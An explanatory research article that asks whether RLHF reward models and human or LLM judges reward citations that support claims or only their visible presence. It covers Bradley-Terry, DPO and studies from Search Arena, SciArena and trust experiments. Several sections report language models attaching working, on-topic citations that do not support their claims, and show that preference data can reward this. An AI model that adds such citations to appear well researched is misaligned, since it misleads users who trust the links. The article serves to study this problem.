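# Do reward models trained on human preference comparisons reward supported claims or only visible citations?

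## Background: preference comparisons, reward models and citations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of their answers. It suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as being helpful or clear. People pick the better of two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. The score is a *proxy reward*, a number that developers can measure and use in place of the quality they want.

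Many chatbots now search the web and attach citations to their sentences. A citation lets readers check a claim, but it also makes an answer look well researched, whether or not the cited page supports the claim. A person comparing two such answers can open the sources or judge by how the answers look, and the reward model learns from the choice either way. The model may therefore learn to favour claims that their sources support, or simply answers that contain citations.

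### From two answers to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. OpenAI established this recipe with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the details.

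OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking breaks down into pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine. Each pair is a *preference comparison*, a record that a judge, usually a person, preferred one of two answers to the same prompt. The record contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the reason for the choice, so picking an answer for its accuracy leaves the same record as picking it for its layout. The choices are also noisy, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

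The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and add a small one that outputs a single number. To connect these numbers with people's choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

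The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.818, so the model predicts that a judge will choose A about 82% of the time. If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln 0.818, or about 0.20, and training changes the scores little. If the judge chose B, the loss is −ln 0.182, or about 1.70. Training then pushes B's score up and A's down, about four and a half times as hard as it would have pushed them the other way if the judge had chosen A.

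The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best language model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So a score of 2.0 alone does not show that an answer is good, or that it is better than an answer to another prompt that scored 1.0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it produces, and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute measure. To find out how a citation affects a reward model's score, a tester has to compare two versions of an answer to the same prompt.

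The formula also simplifies how people choose. It assumes that an answer's quality doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out for the scoring of generated images. But a person might overlook a missing citation until the other answer has one, and the formula has no term for that. Developers accept the simplification because the last step requires the reward model to score a single answer on its own.

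In that last step the language model goes by the name of *policy*. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to the text it learned from. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy trains to maximise

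r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. InstructGPT went through this step on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Apart from the penalty, the reward model's score alone determined which answers the training reinforced.

### Written verdicts, and training without a reward model

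An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to compare or grade answers in words, unlike a reward model that outputs only a number. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for comparing two answers. The model must weigh their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, explain its judgment briefly, and end with a verdict for A, for B or for a tie. Developers use LLM judges to evaluate chatbots, and many also use them to produce preference comparisons more cheaply than people can.

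A reward model can register smaller changes than an LLM judge. If an added citation raises an answer's score from 1.5 to 1.6, the reward model's output shows the increase, but the same citation may not change the judge's verdict. The judge does provide a written explanation that a tester can read, though it may not reflect the real reasons for the verdict.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. The derivation starts from the objective above. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against drift is

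π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one and depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and the loss contains nothing except the policy and its starting point:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]).

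Minimising the DPO loss makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable than the full RLHF pipeline. If the people who compared the answers were biased towards citations, DPO passes that bias to the policy without producing a separate reward model that a tester could examine. However, a tester can still compute β log(π / π₀) for any answer and use it as an implicit score.

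### Four questions about a citation

An inline citation is a mark within an answer that ties a claim to a source, such as a bracketed number, a footnote marker or a link. How much text it covers depends partly on convention. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) presents software that extracts citations from AI-written research reports. The software assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so one citation can apply to several claims.

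The first check on a citation is whether the source exists, which a program can often determine by trying the link. Even models given real search results made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Checking whether the source is on topic takes a glance at the page.

Checking whether a citation supports a claim requires reading the source. A cited source *supports* a claim when its content establishes that claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by asking whether an ordinary reader of the source P would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where s is the claim. The test leaves room for judgment. In one of their examples, the source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for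 three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to add the times and know that these three films make up the trilogy.

A citation can also identify the right document but point to a passage that does not support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, includes altered references in which the court case and page number are real but the passage on that page does not support the proposition.

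A supported claim can still be false, because its source can be wrong, so Rashkin and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of truth. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) likewise write in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". But their instructions mixed truth with support by telling raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. The distinction matters for interpreting preference data because a judge who already knows the subject may prefer the true answer without opening any source, and that comparison doesn't show whether the judge values support.

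An example adapted from Rashkin and colleagues shows how the answers can differ. The musician George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968, at the age of 25. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how old he was when the album came out.

| Answer | Cited source | Exists? | On topic? | Supports the claim? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
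| 25 | An encyclopedia entry with his birth date and the release date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | A review of the album with no mention of his age or birth date | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 25 | A made-up web address | No | No | No | Yes |
| 24 | A fan page that wrongly gives his age as 24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The album review is the easiest bad citation to miss because the link works, the page is about the right record and the claim is correct. But the review contains no information about Harrison's age.

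Real systems often cite working, relevant pages that don't support their claims. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports in answer to research questions and checked each citation against the page behind it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but only 48% of the citations supported their claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support, at 77%. (The researchers call this measure "fact check", but it tests whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.) An LLM judge made these decisions and counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true rates of support may be somewhat higher, though it would take a great many errors to account for GPT-5.4's 46-point gap between relevance and support.

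A citation may also support a claim only in part. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on open questions in biomedicine, used an LLM judge to classify 3,342 citations of real papers in DeepSeek-V4's answers. The judge found that 41% supported the claim, 46% supported it in part and 13% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 8%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may well have missed support in the full text of some papers.

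### Who sees the source

People who compare answers can usually open the sources but don't have to. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website of the same name, where visitors ask their own question and see answers from two unnamed models side by side. The answers contain clickable citations and a list of links that opens on request. Visitors can vote at any time for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", without opening a link first.

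Expert judges are better placed because they may recognise a misused paper from memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers for the first phase of *SciArena*, a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. A few projects have shown raters the evidence itself. In *WebGPT*, for example, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave raters passages quoted from the cited pages.

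Automated judges commonly get no source text. Zhao and colleagues gave theirs the question and the two answers, and the prompt that Lambert reprints has no place for source text either. A standard reward model takes the prompt and one answer as input. That input includes the citation's text, perhaps with a telling title or the name of a respected website, but not the page behind the link unless developers paste it in. Without the page's text, the model would give the answer the same score even if the page were changed to contradict the claim.

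## What it means for a score to be sensitive to support

A citation can raise an answer's score because the cited source establishes the claim or merely because the citation is there. To tell which, a tester needs several versions of the same answer that differ only in the citation.

### Four versions of one answer

This example again uses the question about George Harrison's age, with the answer "He was 25". Unlike a standard reward model, the one here receives the text of any cited page along with the question and the answer. The scores are illustrative.

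| Version | Cited page | What the page contains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | None | Nothing | 1.0 |
| Irrelevant source | A guide to tuning a guitar | Nothing about Harrison | 1.6 |
| Supporting source | An encyclopedia entry | His birth date and the album's release date | 1.7 |
| Contradicting source | A fan page | A statement that he was 24 | 1.6 |

The *presence effect* is the change in score when an answer without a citation gains one that does not support its claim. Here it is 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6. The *support effect* is the change in score when a supporting source replaces a non-supporting one and all else stays the same. Here it is 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1.

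The Bradley–Terry formula converts both numbers into predicted choices. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the model predicts that a judge would pick the answer citing the guitar guide over the uncited answer 65% of the time. It predicts that the judge would pick the answer citing the encyclopedia entry over the one citing the guitar guide 52% of the time. Compared with no citation, a supporting citation raises the score by 0.7 and a useless one raises it by 0.6.

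A score is *support-insensitive* when its support effect is at or near zero, whatever the size of its presence effect. The model in the table comes close. It also scores the answer no lower when the cited source is the fan page, which disputes the answer, than when it is the guitar guide, which is irrelevant. Another model might lower the score only for a source that contradicts the answer, so a tester should state which kind of non-supporting source the comparison used.

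Both effects are causal, and their definitions follow *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024). *RATE* defines the effect of an attribute on a reward model as the average difference in score between two versions of a response that differ only in that attribute. Comparing existing answers with and without citations could also measure the effects of other differences between them. In one of the paper's examples, the negative texts in a dataset happen to contain more typos, so comparing them with the positive texts picks up the effect of typos too. Answers with citations may likewise be longer or more careful than answers without, so a reward model that ignored citations completely could still give them higher scores on average.

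Reber and colleagues also point out that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. The presence effect concerns adding. Deleting a citation from an answer whose sentences refer to it ("as the report explains") might lower the score more than adding one to an answer without citations would raise it.

People show something similar to both effects. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations. Others saw links from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, or links drawn at random from other participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, but they raised it less than relevant ones. The difference between random and relevant citations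 only approximates a support effect, because the researchers did not check whether the relevant pages established the claims.

### When the source is missing from the input

A standard reward model does not receive the cited page, so its score stays the same when the document behind an unchanged marker such as "[1]" changes. The support effect is then exactly zero. This is true for a reward model of any size, even if every person who compared answers read every source, because the model still does not receive the document.

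*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses "grounding", a broader term than support, for how well an answer rests on its evidence. It describes grounding as a relation among the answer, its citations and the retrieved documents. The same wording can be well grounded in one set of documents and unsupported in another.

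Selvam and Ghosh (2026) built cases of this kind in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. One source passage reported that attendance in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, rose 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season. They changed the figure to 35% and had language models answer from the altered passage. The altered passage supports the answer "attendance rose 35%", while the original contradicts it. A reward model that receives only the question and the answer must give that answer the same score whichever passage is the source.

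Selvam and Ghosh then gave LLM judges the original passages. In 1,212 verdicts on answers that repeated an altered fact, the judges flagged an error 85% of the time. Judges given the source can therefore catch most mismatches of this kind, although they may have known from memory that some of the altered facts were false, without relying on the passage.

A reward model without access to the sources can still learn how often answers of a certain kind are supported. If precise figures with citations are usually supported, scoring them higher is a sensible guess. But this guess is an average over documents the model never receives, so the model cannot distinguish a supported answer from an unsupported one with the same text.

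LLM judges that get no source text have the same limitation, even when their instructions mention citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) asked four such judges to assess pairs of scientific answers on criteria that included "appropriate use of citations".

The support effect need not be zero when the answer names its source, because replacing one named source with another changes the reward model's input. If the reward model was built from a language model, its score may reflect what the language model learned about a famous source's contents, or how unlikely a guide to tuning a guitar is to give Harrison's age.

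Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to recommend papers on 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references it produced, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no known paper. The model reproduced references almost word for word once a paper had about 1,200 citations, and it was much less accurate for obscure ones. These results cover only the details of the reference, and remembering what a paper found is harder.

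A plausible title is also a poor guide to whether a paper supports a claim. *MagTrace* (2026) studied AI systems that find magnetic properties of materials in the scientific literature, including a language model that answered without searching. When that model cited a real paper with an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time. The model had chosen those papers from memory, so a reward model with a similar memory would probably miss many of the same mismatches. Nor could a reward model use memory to check a bare number in brackets, a private document, or a web page that has changed since training.

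These limits make a reward model insensitive to support because the information is absent from its input. A model can also learn to score answers in a way that gives the source text little influence, even when that text is in its input. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models and several specialist reward models on pairs of answers that came with the retrieved documents. Before further training, accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence about sensitivity to support, because the benchmark also covered refusals, completeness and conciseness, and most of the models favoured shorter answers.

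Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) give a cleaner example in *Cited but Unused*, though it concerns an entailment checker (a model that estimates whether a passage implies a sentence) rather than a reward model. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, such as a date, with a false one and had a language model answer again. Sometimes the model gave the original value from memory and still attached a citation. One language model did this 35 times, and the cited passage never contained the value in the answer. Although the checker had the passage in its input, it rated these claims as better supported, on average, than claims that repeated the value in the passage (0.33 against 0.21).

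Better preference data might help a reward model that receives the source but has learned to ignore it, but it cannot help one whose input lacks the source.

### Bias, error and other faults

Preferring many citations is different from being insensitive to support. Hou and colleagues measure both the number of citations in an answer and their diversity, meaning how evenly they spread over different sources, calculated as Shannon entropy. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0 bits, while one that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2 bits. A judge can prefer a higher or lower value of either measure without opening a source. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, five citations raised trust no more than one did, but random citations still raised it, so indifference to the number of citations doesn't show that a judge checks them.

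Sensitivity to support is also different from factual accuracy. A reward model that scores "24" above "25" makes a factual error, even if the fan page supports "24". A tester looks for factual errors by changing the claim, but measures the support effect by changing the source while keeping the claim the same.

It is less obvious how support-insensitivity relates to bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, write a judge's verdict as

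verdict = f(Q, Z, C),

where Q is how well the answers do the task, Z is irrelevant features such as tone or formatting, and C is the surrounding context. An ideal verdict depends on Q alone. *Judgment bias* occurs when changes in Z or C shift the verdict systematically while Q stays fixed. *Judgment error* occurs when the judge misestimates Q for lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, for instance by accepting that the square root of 36 is 7.

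One of the biases they study is authority bias, a preference for answers with citations or authoritative references regardless of correctness. They illustrate it with an answer that cites the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* for the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. To separate bias from error, they count only cases in which the judge chose correctly before they added the irrelevant feature.

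On these definitions, one effect in the Harrison example is a bias and the other is an error. Citing the guitar guide does not improve the answer, so the 0.6 it adds to the score is bias. Replacing the guide with the encyclopedia entry does improve the answer, so a score that hardly changes misestimates Q, which is an error. A reward model could therefore be free of authority bias and still be support-insensitive. For example, if it scored all four versions 1.0, it would give good citations no more credit than useless ones or none at all.

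The error could have different causes. A judge may lack the knowledge to tell whether a clinical trial establishes a medical claim. A reward model that never receives the trial report can't apply whatever knowledge it has to the report. A judge may also recognise support but give it no weight when choosing between answers. One way to test an LLM judge with access to the source is to ask it directly whether the page supports the claim. If it answers correctly but its preferences still do not change with the source, lack of knowledge is not the explanation.

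Zhou and colleagues treat Q as a function of the instruction and the answer, which leaves out the cited document. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that true quality depends only on the question and on attributes of the answer. They want reward models to respond to attributes that cause quality, such as factuality, and to ignore those that merely accompany it, such as length. But whether a citation supports a claim also depends on the cited document. Both frameworks can accommodate support if the source text counts as part of the prompt. Support is then one of the attributes that should affect the score, and the mere presence of a citation is one that should not.

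### Hard cases

The simplest of the hard cases is a true claim with the wrong source. If an answer says "He was 25," a support-sensitive score should rise when the encyclopedia entry replaces the guitar guide as the citation, because only the entry lets a doubtful reader confirm the answer. The definition deliberately holds the claim fixed, so the score should rise even though the claim is correct either way and a user who only wants the number is served equally well by both.

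Conversely, a language model can answer from memory and then attach a source that happens to agree. Abbas and colleagues call such a citation correct but not faithful, since the source did not influence the answer. It counts as support here because a reader checking the claim is no worse off, wherever the answer came from.

Sometimes the source supports only a weaker claim, as when a biography establishes that Harrison was in his twenties but not that he was 25. *InsightRAG* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific surveys, has a judge mark such a claim as partially supported because it overstates the source. Its published support rate combines partial and full support. *DR Tulu* (2025), on training a research assistant by reinforcement learning, gives full support 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. The support effect can be measured across the same three levels.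 A reward model's score might rise when the biography replaces the guitar guide but not when the encyclopedia entry replaces the biography, which would mean that the model does not penalize exaggeration. A single figure for the support effect would not show this.

If a citation gives the wrong year but a reader can still find the right paper, the paper supports the claim just as well. A test that only alters years therefore measures sensitivity to bibliographic accuracy. The year does matter to support when it identifies the document, as with a company's annual reports. *CiteCheck* (2026), a method for detecting made-up references, treats a year that is off by one or two as a minor error as long as the paper is still recognisable. *CiteAudit* (2026) appears stricter because its formal definition calls a reference hallucinated if no real record matches all the essential details, including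 the year. Neither definition depends on what the work contains. Wrong years are also common, and Niimi found that GPT-4.1 had hardly learned publication years at all.

Some correct claims, such as that Harrison was a member of the Beatles, need no citation. The reward in *DR Tulu* accounts for this by checking whether each uncited claim needs one. The support effect can still be measured for claims that don't, but a small effect is not a fault, because a good source adds little. Tests for support-insensitivity should therefore use claims that a reader could reasonably doubt.

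### When rewarding presence is reasonable

A reward model without access to sources has to give a supported citation and an unsupported one the same score if their text is identical, and the best score depends on how often such citations are supported. Suppose a supported citation is worth 1 point to a reader and an unsupported one is worth −1 because it misleads. At the 77% rate of support that Onweller and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.5, the average citation is worth 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 points, so rewarding the presence of citations makes sense. At GPT-5.4's rate of 48%, the average is −0.04, so the same reward would be slightly harmful. Different point values would change these results, but a reward for presence that suits one language model may still be wrong for another, or for the same model after further training.

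The other defence of citations is that they make checking possible. A reader cannot follow up a claim without a source, and even a bad citation lets a careful reader discover that the evidence is missing. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means not monitoring them. They argue that the opportunity to check can make an answer more trustworthy whether or not anyone checks.

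Their own results show how much this defence depends on readers checking the citations. Participants checked them in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, about 10%, and checking meant just moving the mouse over a marker to see the web address. Answers with random citations that a participant had checked received an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Random citations thus seem to raise trust largely because readers don't check them. Readers can see immediately that a claim has no citation, but they have to open the guitar guide to find out that it has nothing to do with Harrison's age.

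## Whether people's comparisons reward support

Two websites have collected thousands of votes on pairs of cited answers, and their results conflict. On Search Arena, where anyone could vote, irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting citations were. On SciArena, where researchers voted, supporting citations were associated with winning and bad citations with losing.

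### Votes by the public

Miroyan and colleagues gathered 12,652 votes on Search Arena between 18 March and 8 May 2025. To estimate how citations relate to the votes, they added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the language models that wrote the two answers. Each z is the normalised difference between the answers in one feature, such as the number of citations, and each γ is a coefficient that the researchers estimate from the votes. The formula includes the strengths because a strong model might happen to cite heavily, and its wins would then make citations look more popular than they are.

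The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. A one-unit increase in the difference in citations (one step on the normalised scale, not one citation) multiplies the odds that the answer with more citations wins by e^0.209, or about 1.23. Between two evenly matched models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to a 58% chance.

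People who prefer more citations might still be rewarding support, if most of the citations back up their claims. The researchers sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, such as factual lookup, analysis and recommendation. They downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages and ended up with 780 usable conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims with their citations, compared every claim with the cited page, and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Human experts checked some of the labels. The researchers then entered the number of citations of each kind into the regression as a separate feature.

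Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, which multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33. Irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.273, which multiplies the odds by 1.31. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The coefficient for irrelevant citations roughly corresponds to the presence effect. The difference between the supporting and irrelevant coefficients, 0.012, roughly corresponds to the support effect and would raise the odds by about 1%.

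Miroyan and colleagues' sample is too small to establish their conclusion that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. With 780 votes, a coefficient in this kind of regression has a standard error of at least about 2/√780, or 0.07, if the feature has a standard deviation of one. The standard error of the difference between two such coefficients is then about 0.10, so the votes are compatible with any true difference between roughly −0.2 and 0.2. A difference of 0.2 would mean that supporting citations raise the odds of winning by 22% more than irrelevant ones do. The votes are good evidence that irrelevant citations were associated with winning, but weaker evidence that supporting citations had no additional benefit.

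When the researchers inspected the irrelevant citations, they found invented connections, sources on related topics, and claims that differed subtly from what the page said. Many of these would be as easy to miss as the review of George Harrison's album. Labelling mistakes probably also narrowed the gap, because miscategorised citations tend to make the two categories look alike.

Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and at least two other features of the answers, their length and the amount of searching behind them, could produce the same pattern. Voters liked longer answers, which contain more claims and therefore more citations of every kind. The researchers don't mention controlling for length when they describe the regression on labelled citations. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its contests when it retrieved a large amount of web content and 57.6%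 when it retrieved a medium amount. More searching can improve an answer and also bring in more citations, including irrelevant ones, so voters could seem to reward irrelevant citations even if they never looked at any.

Voters' choices varied with the kind of website cited. With the number of citations held fixed, answers did slightly better when they cited technology sites (0.073), community sites and blogs (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia (−0.071). The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for recent news. In one of their examples, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one that cited Wikipedia. Voters may have noticed the names of the sites or just the fresher information in the answer, and they could have done either without checking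 whether the page supported the claim.

### Votes by researchers

SciArena had collected 20,832 votes by January 2026. Zhao and colleagues sampled 3,000 of those votes to analyze citations and had OpenAI's o4-mini compare each citation with text from the cited paper. They grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations and fitted the same kind of regression as Miroyan and colleagues.

| Feature | Search Arena: coefficient | Search Arena: odds multiplied by | SciArena: coefficient | SciArena: odds multiplied by |
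|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 1.23 | 0.039 | 1.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 1.33 | 0.155 | 1.17 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 1.31 | −0.154 (with contradicting) | 0.86 |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | – | Counted with irrelevant | – |
| Length | 0.334 | 1.40 | 0.141 | 1.15 |

The number of citations hardly mattered on SciArena, but their quality did. The coefficient for good citations was 0.309 higher than the one for bad citations, which corresponds to odds about 36% higher. By the same rough calculation as before, the margin of error with 3,000 votes is about 0.1 either way, so the difference is clearly above zero. Comparing it with Search Arena's 0.012 is less exact because the features are normalised separately, so one unit of supporting citations need not be the same number of citations as one unit of irrelevant ones. The two sites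 differ most clearly on bad citations, which were associated with wins on Search Arena and losses on SciArena.

SciArena's votes were also fairly consistent. When a second expert from a closely related field judged the same pair of answers, the two agreed 82% of the time. Experts who judged a pair again after at least two weeks made the same choice 94% of the time. On Search Arena, three experts agreed with the original voters on 68% of 100 sampled votes, excluding ties. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, since only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted. But noisier votes make it harder to detect any preference, including a preference for supported claims.

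The SciArena result does not show that researchers opened the cited papers. They may have rejected answers they already knew to be false, and false claims will often have bad citations. Bad citations may also come with other faults. Zhao and colleagues studied 100 cases in which voters rejected both answers or preferred another model's answer to one from a top-ranked model. The five most common problems were conflict with the cited papers, failure to answer the question, too little detail, misunderstood technical terms and poor organisation. An answer that gets a technical term wrong may well misreport a paper that uses it, and the voter could be reacting to either mistake.

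### More citations or more varied ones

Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and reached a different result on the number of citations. Researchers preferred answers with fewer citations, provided that these were spread over more sources. The mixed-effects regression let the baseline and some effects vary between language models, subjects and question types. It included the number, diversity and age of the citations, the length of the answer, and how much of the answer's content was missing from the other answer.

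Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs, without the cited papers, to four LLM judges. Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are general-purpose models, while Skywork-Critic was trained specifically to judge answers. The table shows by how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

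| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

All four judges favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did. Three also favoured longer answers, for which the researchers showed no reliable preference. The fourth, Skywork, did not favour longer answers, but it penalised additional citations far more heavily than the other judges or the researchers did. The age of the cited papers made no significant difference to the researchers or to any judge. Replacing researchers with an LLM judge therefore changes which features the preference data reward, and the change depends on the judge. Zhao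 and colleagues separately tested judges on 2,000 SciArena votes, and the best, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human choice only 65% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues had found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations on SciArena. One reason Hou and colleagues' estimate is negative is that they hold diversity fixed. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2 bits. Citing each of them twice doubles the citations to eight but leaves diversity at 2 bits, while citing eight papers once each raises it to 3 bits. With diversity held fixed, extra citations are mostly repeated references to the same papers, which voters may find tiresome. A regression without diversity combines the effects of repeated references and new sources in one coefficient.

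Leaving out citation diversity explains only part of the gap. For evenly matched answers, a coefficient of 0.039 raises the chance of winning by about 1 percentage point, whereas the later analysis found a fall of 3.5 points. The gap is therefore about 4.5 points, if a unit means roughly the same in both. Hou and colleagues checked how well each feature could be predicted from the others, and their results imply that the correlation between the number and the diversity of citations is below about 0.71. Omitting diversity could therefore shift the estimate by at most about 1.3 points (0.71 × 1.8).

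Other controls probably account for more. Voters liked answers with material that the other answer lacked, and an answer with more citations is likely to contain more of it. If a regression doesn't control for that material, its estimate of the effect of citations will include some of the material's effect.

The samples also differ. Hou and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers had at least one citation, so their estimate excludes the effect of going from no citations to some. If researchers dislike uncited answers, that effect would raise the other estimate. A scientist could, without contradiction, reject an answer with no references and also find twenty references to the same three papers excessive.

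The second dataset in the reanalysis, ResearchQA, is much smaller, with 169 usable pairs judged by 31 PhD-level annotators. All the pairs compare GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pattern was similar. A one-standard-deviation lead in diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 percentage points, and the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 6.5. The citation estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to just below zero.

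ResearchQA answers also end with a numbered reference list, which sometimes doesn't match the text. An answer may cite "[7]" when the list stops at six, for example. People penalised such mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation. None of the LLM judges penalised them significantly, although the mismatches are visible in the answer itself. (The judges did react when Hou and colleagues scrambled titles or changed years in the reference lists.)

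The human result shows that expert readers notice citation faults they can see without opening the cited papers, but not that they reward support. A reference list can match the text even when none of the papers establishes the claims, and no feature in the regression measures whether they do.

### Experiments on trust

Experiments can show how people respond to the same answer with different citations, which votes on existing answers can't. However, the two experiments described here measured trust in a single answer rather than a choice between two.

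*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered, randomised experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. Participants trusted AI search less than traditional search on average. Links and citations significantly increased their trust in AI search, even when the links were incorrect or made up. Because the experiment was randomised, this increase can be attributed to the presence of links and citations and cannot be explained by cited answers being longer or better researched.

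The experiment by Ding and colleagues has a similar advantage. Its software added links only after ChatGPT had written the answer, so the text did not depend on the kind of citation a participant saw. This removes length and search effort, the two main alternative explanations of the Search Arena result.

The study's evidence that relevant links earn more trust than random ones is stronger than its evidence that random links earn more trust than none. Its regression has a positive term for the presence of citations and a negative term for random citations, and the effect of random links compared with no links is the sum of the two. The only direct comparison between random links and none covers answers whose links participants had checked, and it found no significant difference. The larger American experiment gives better evidence that bad citations raise trust.

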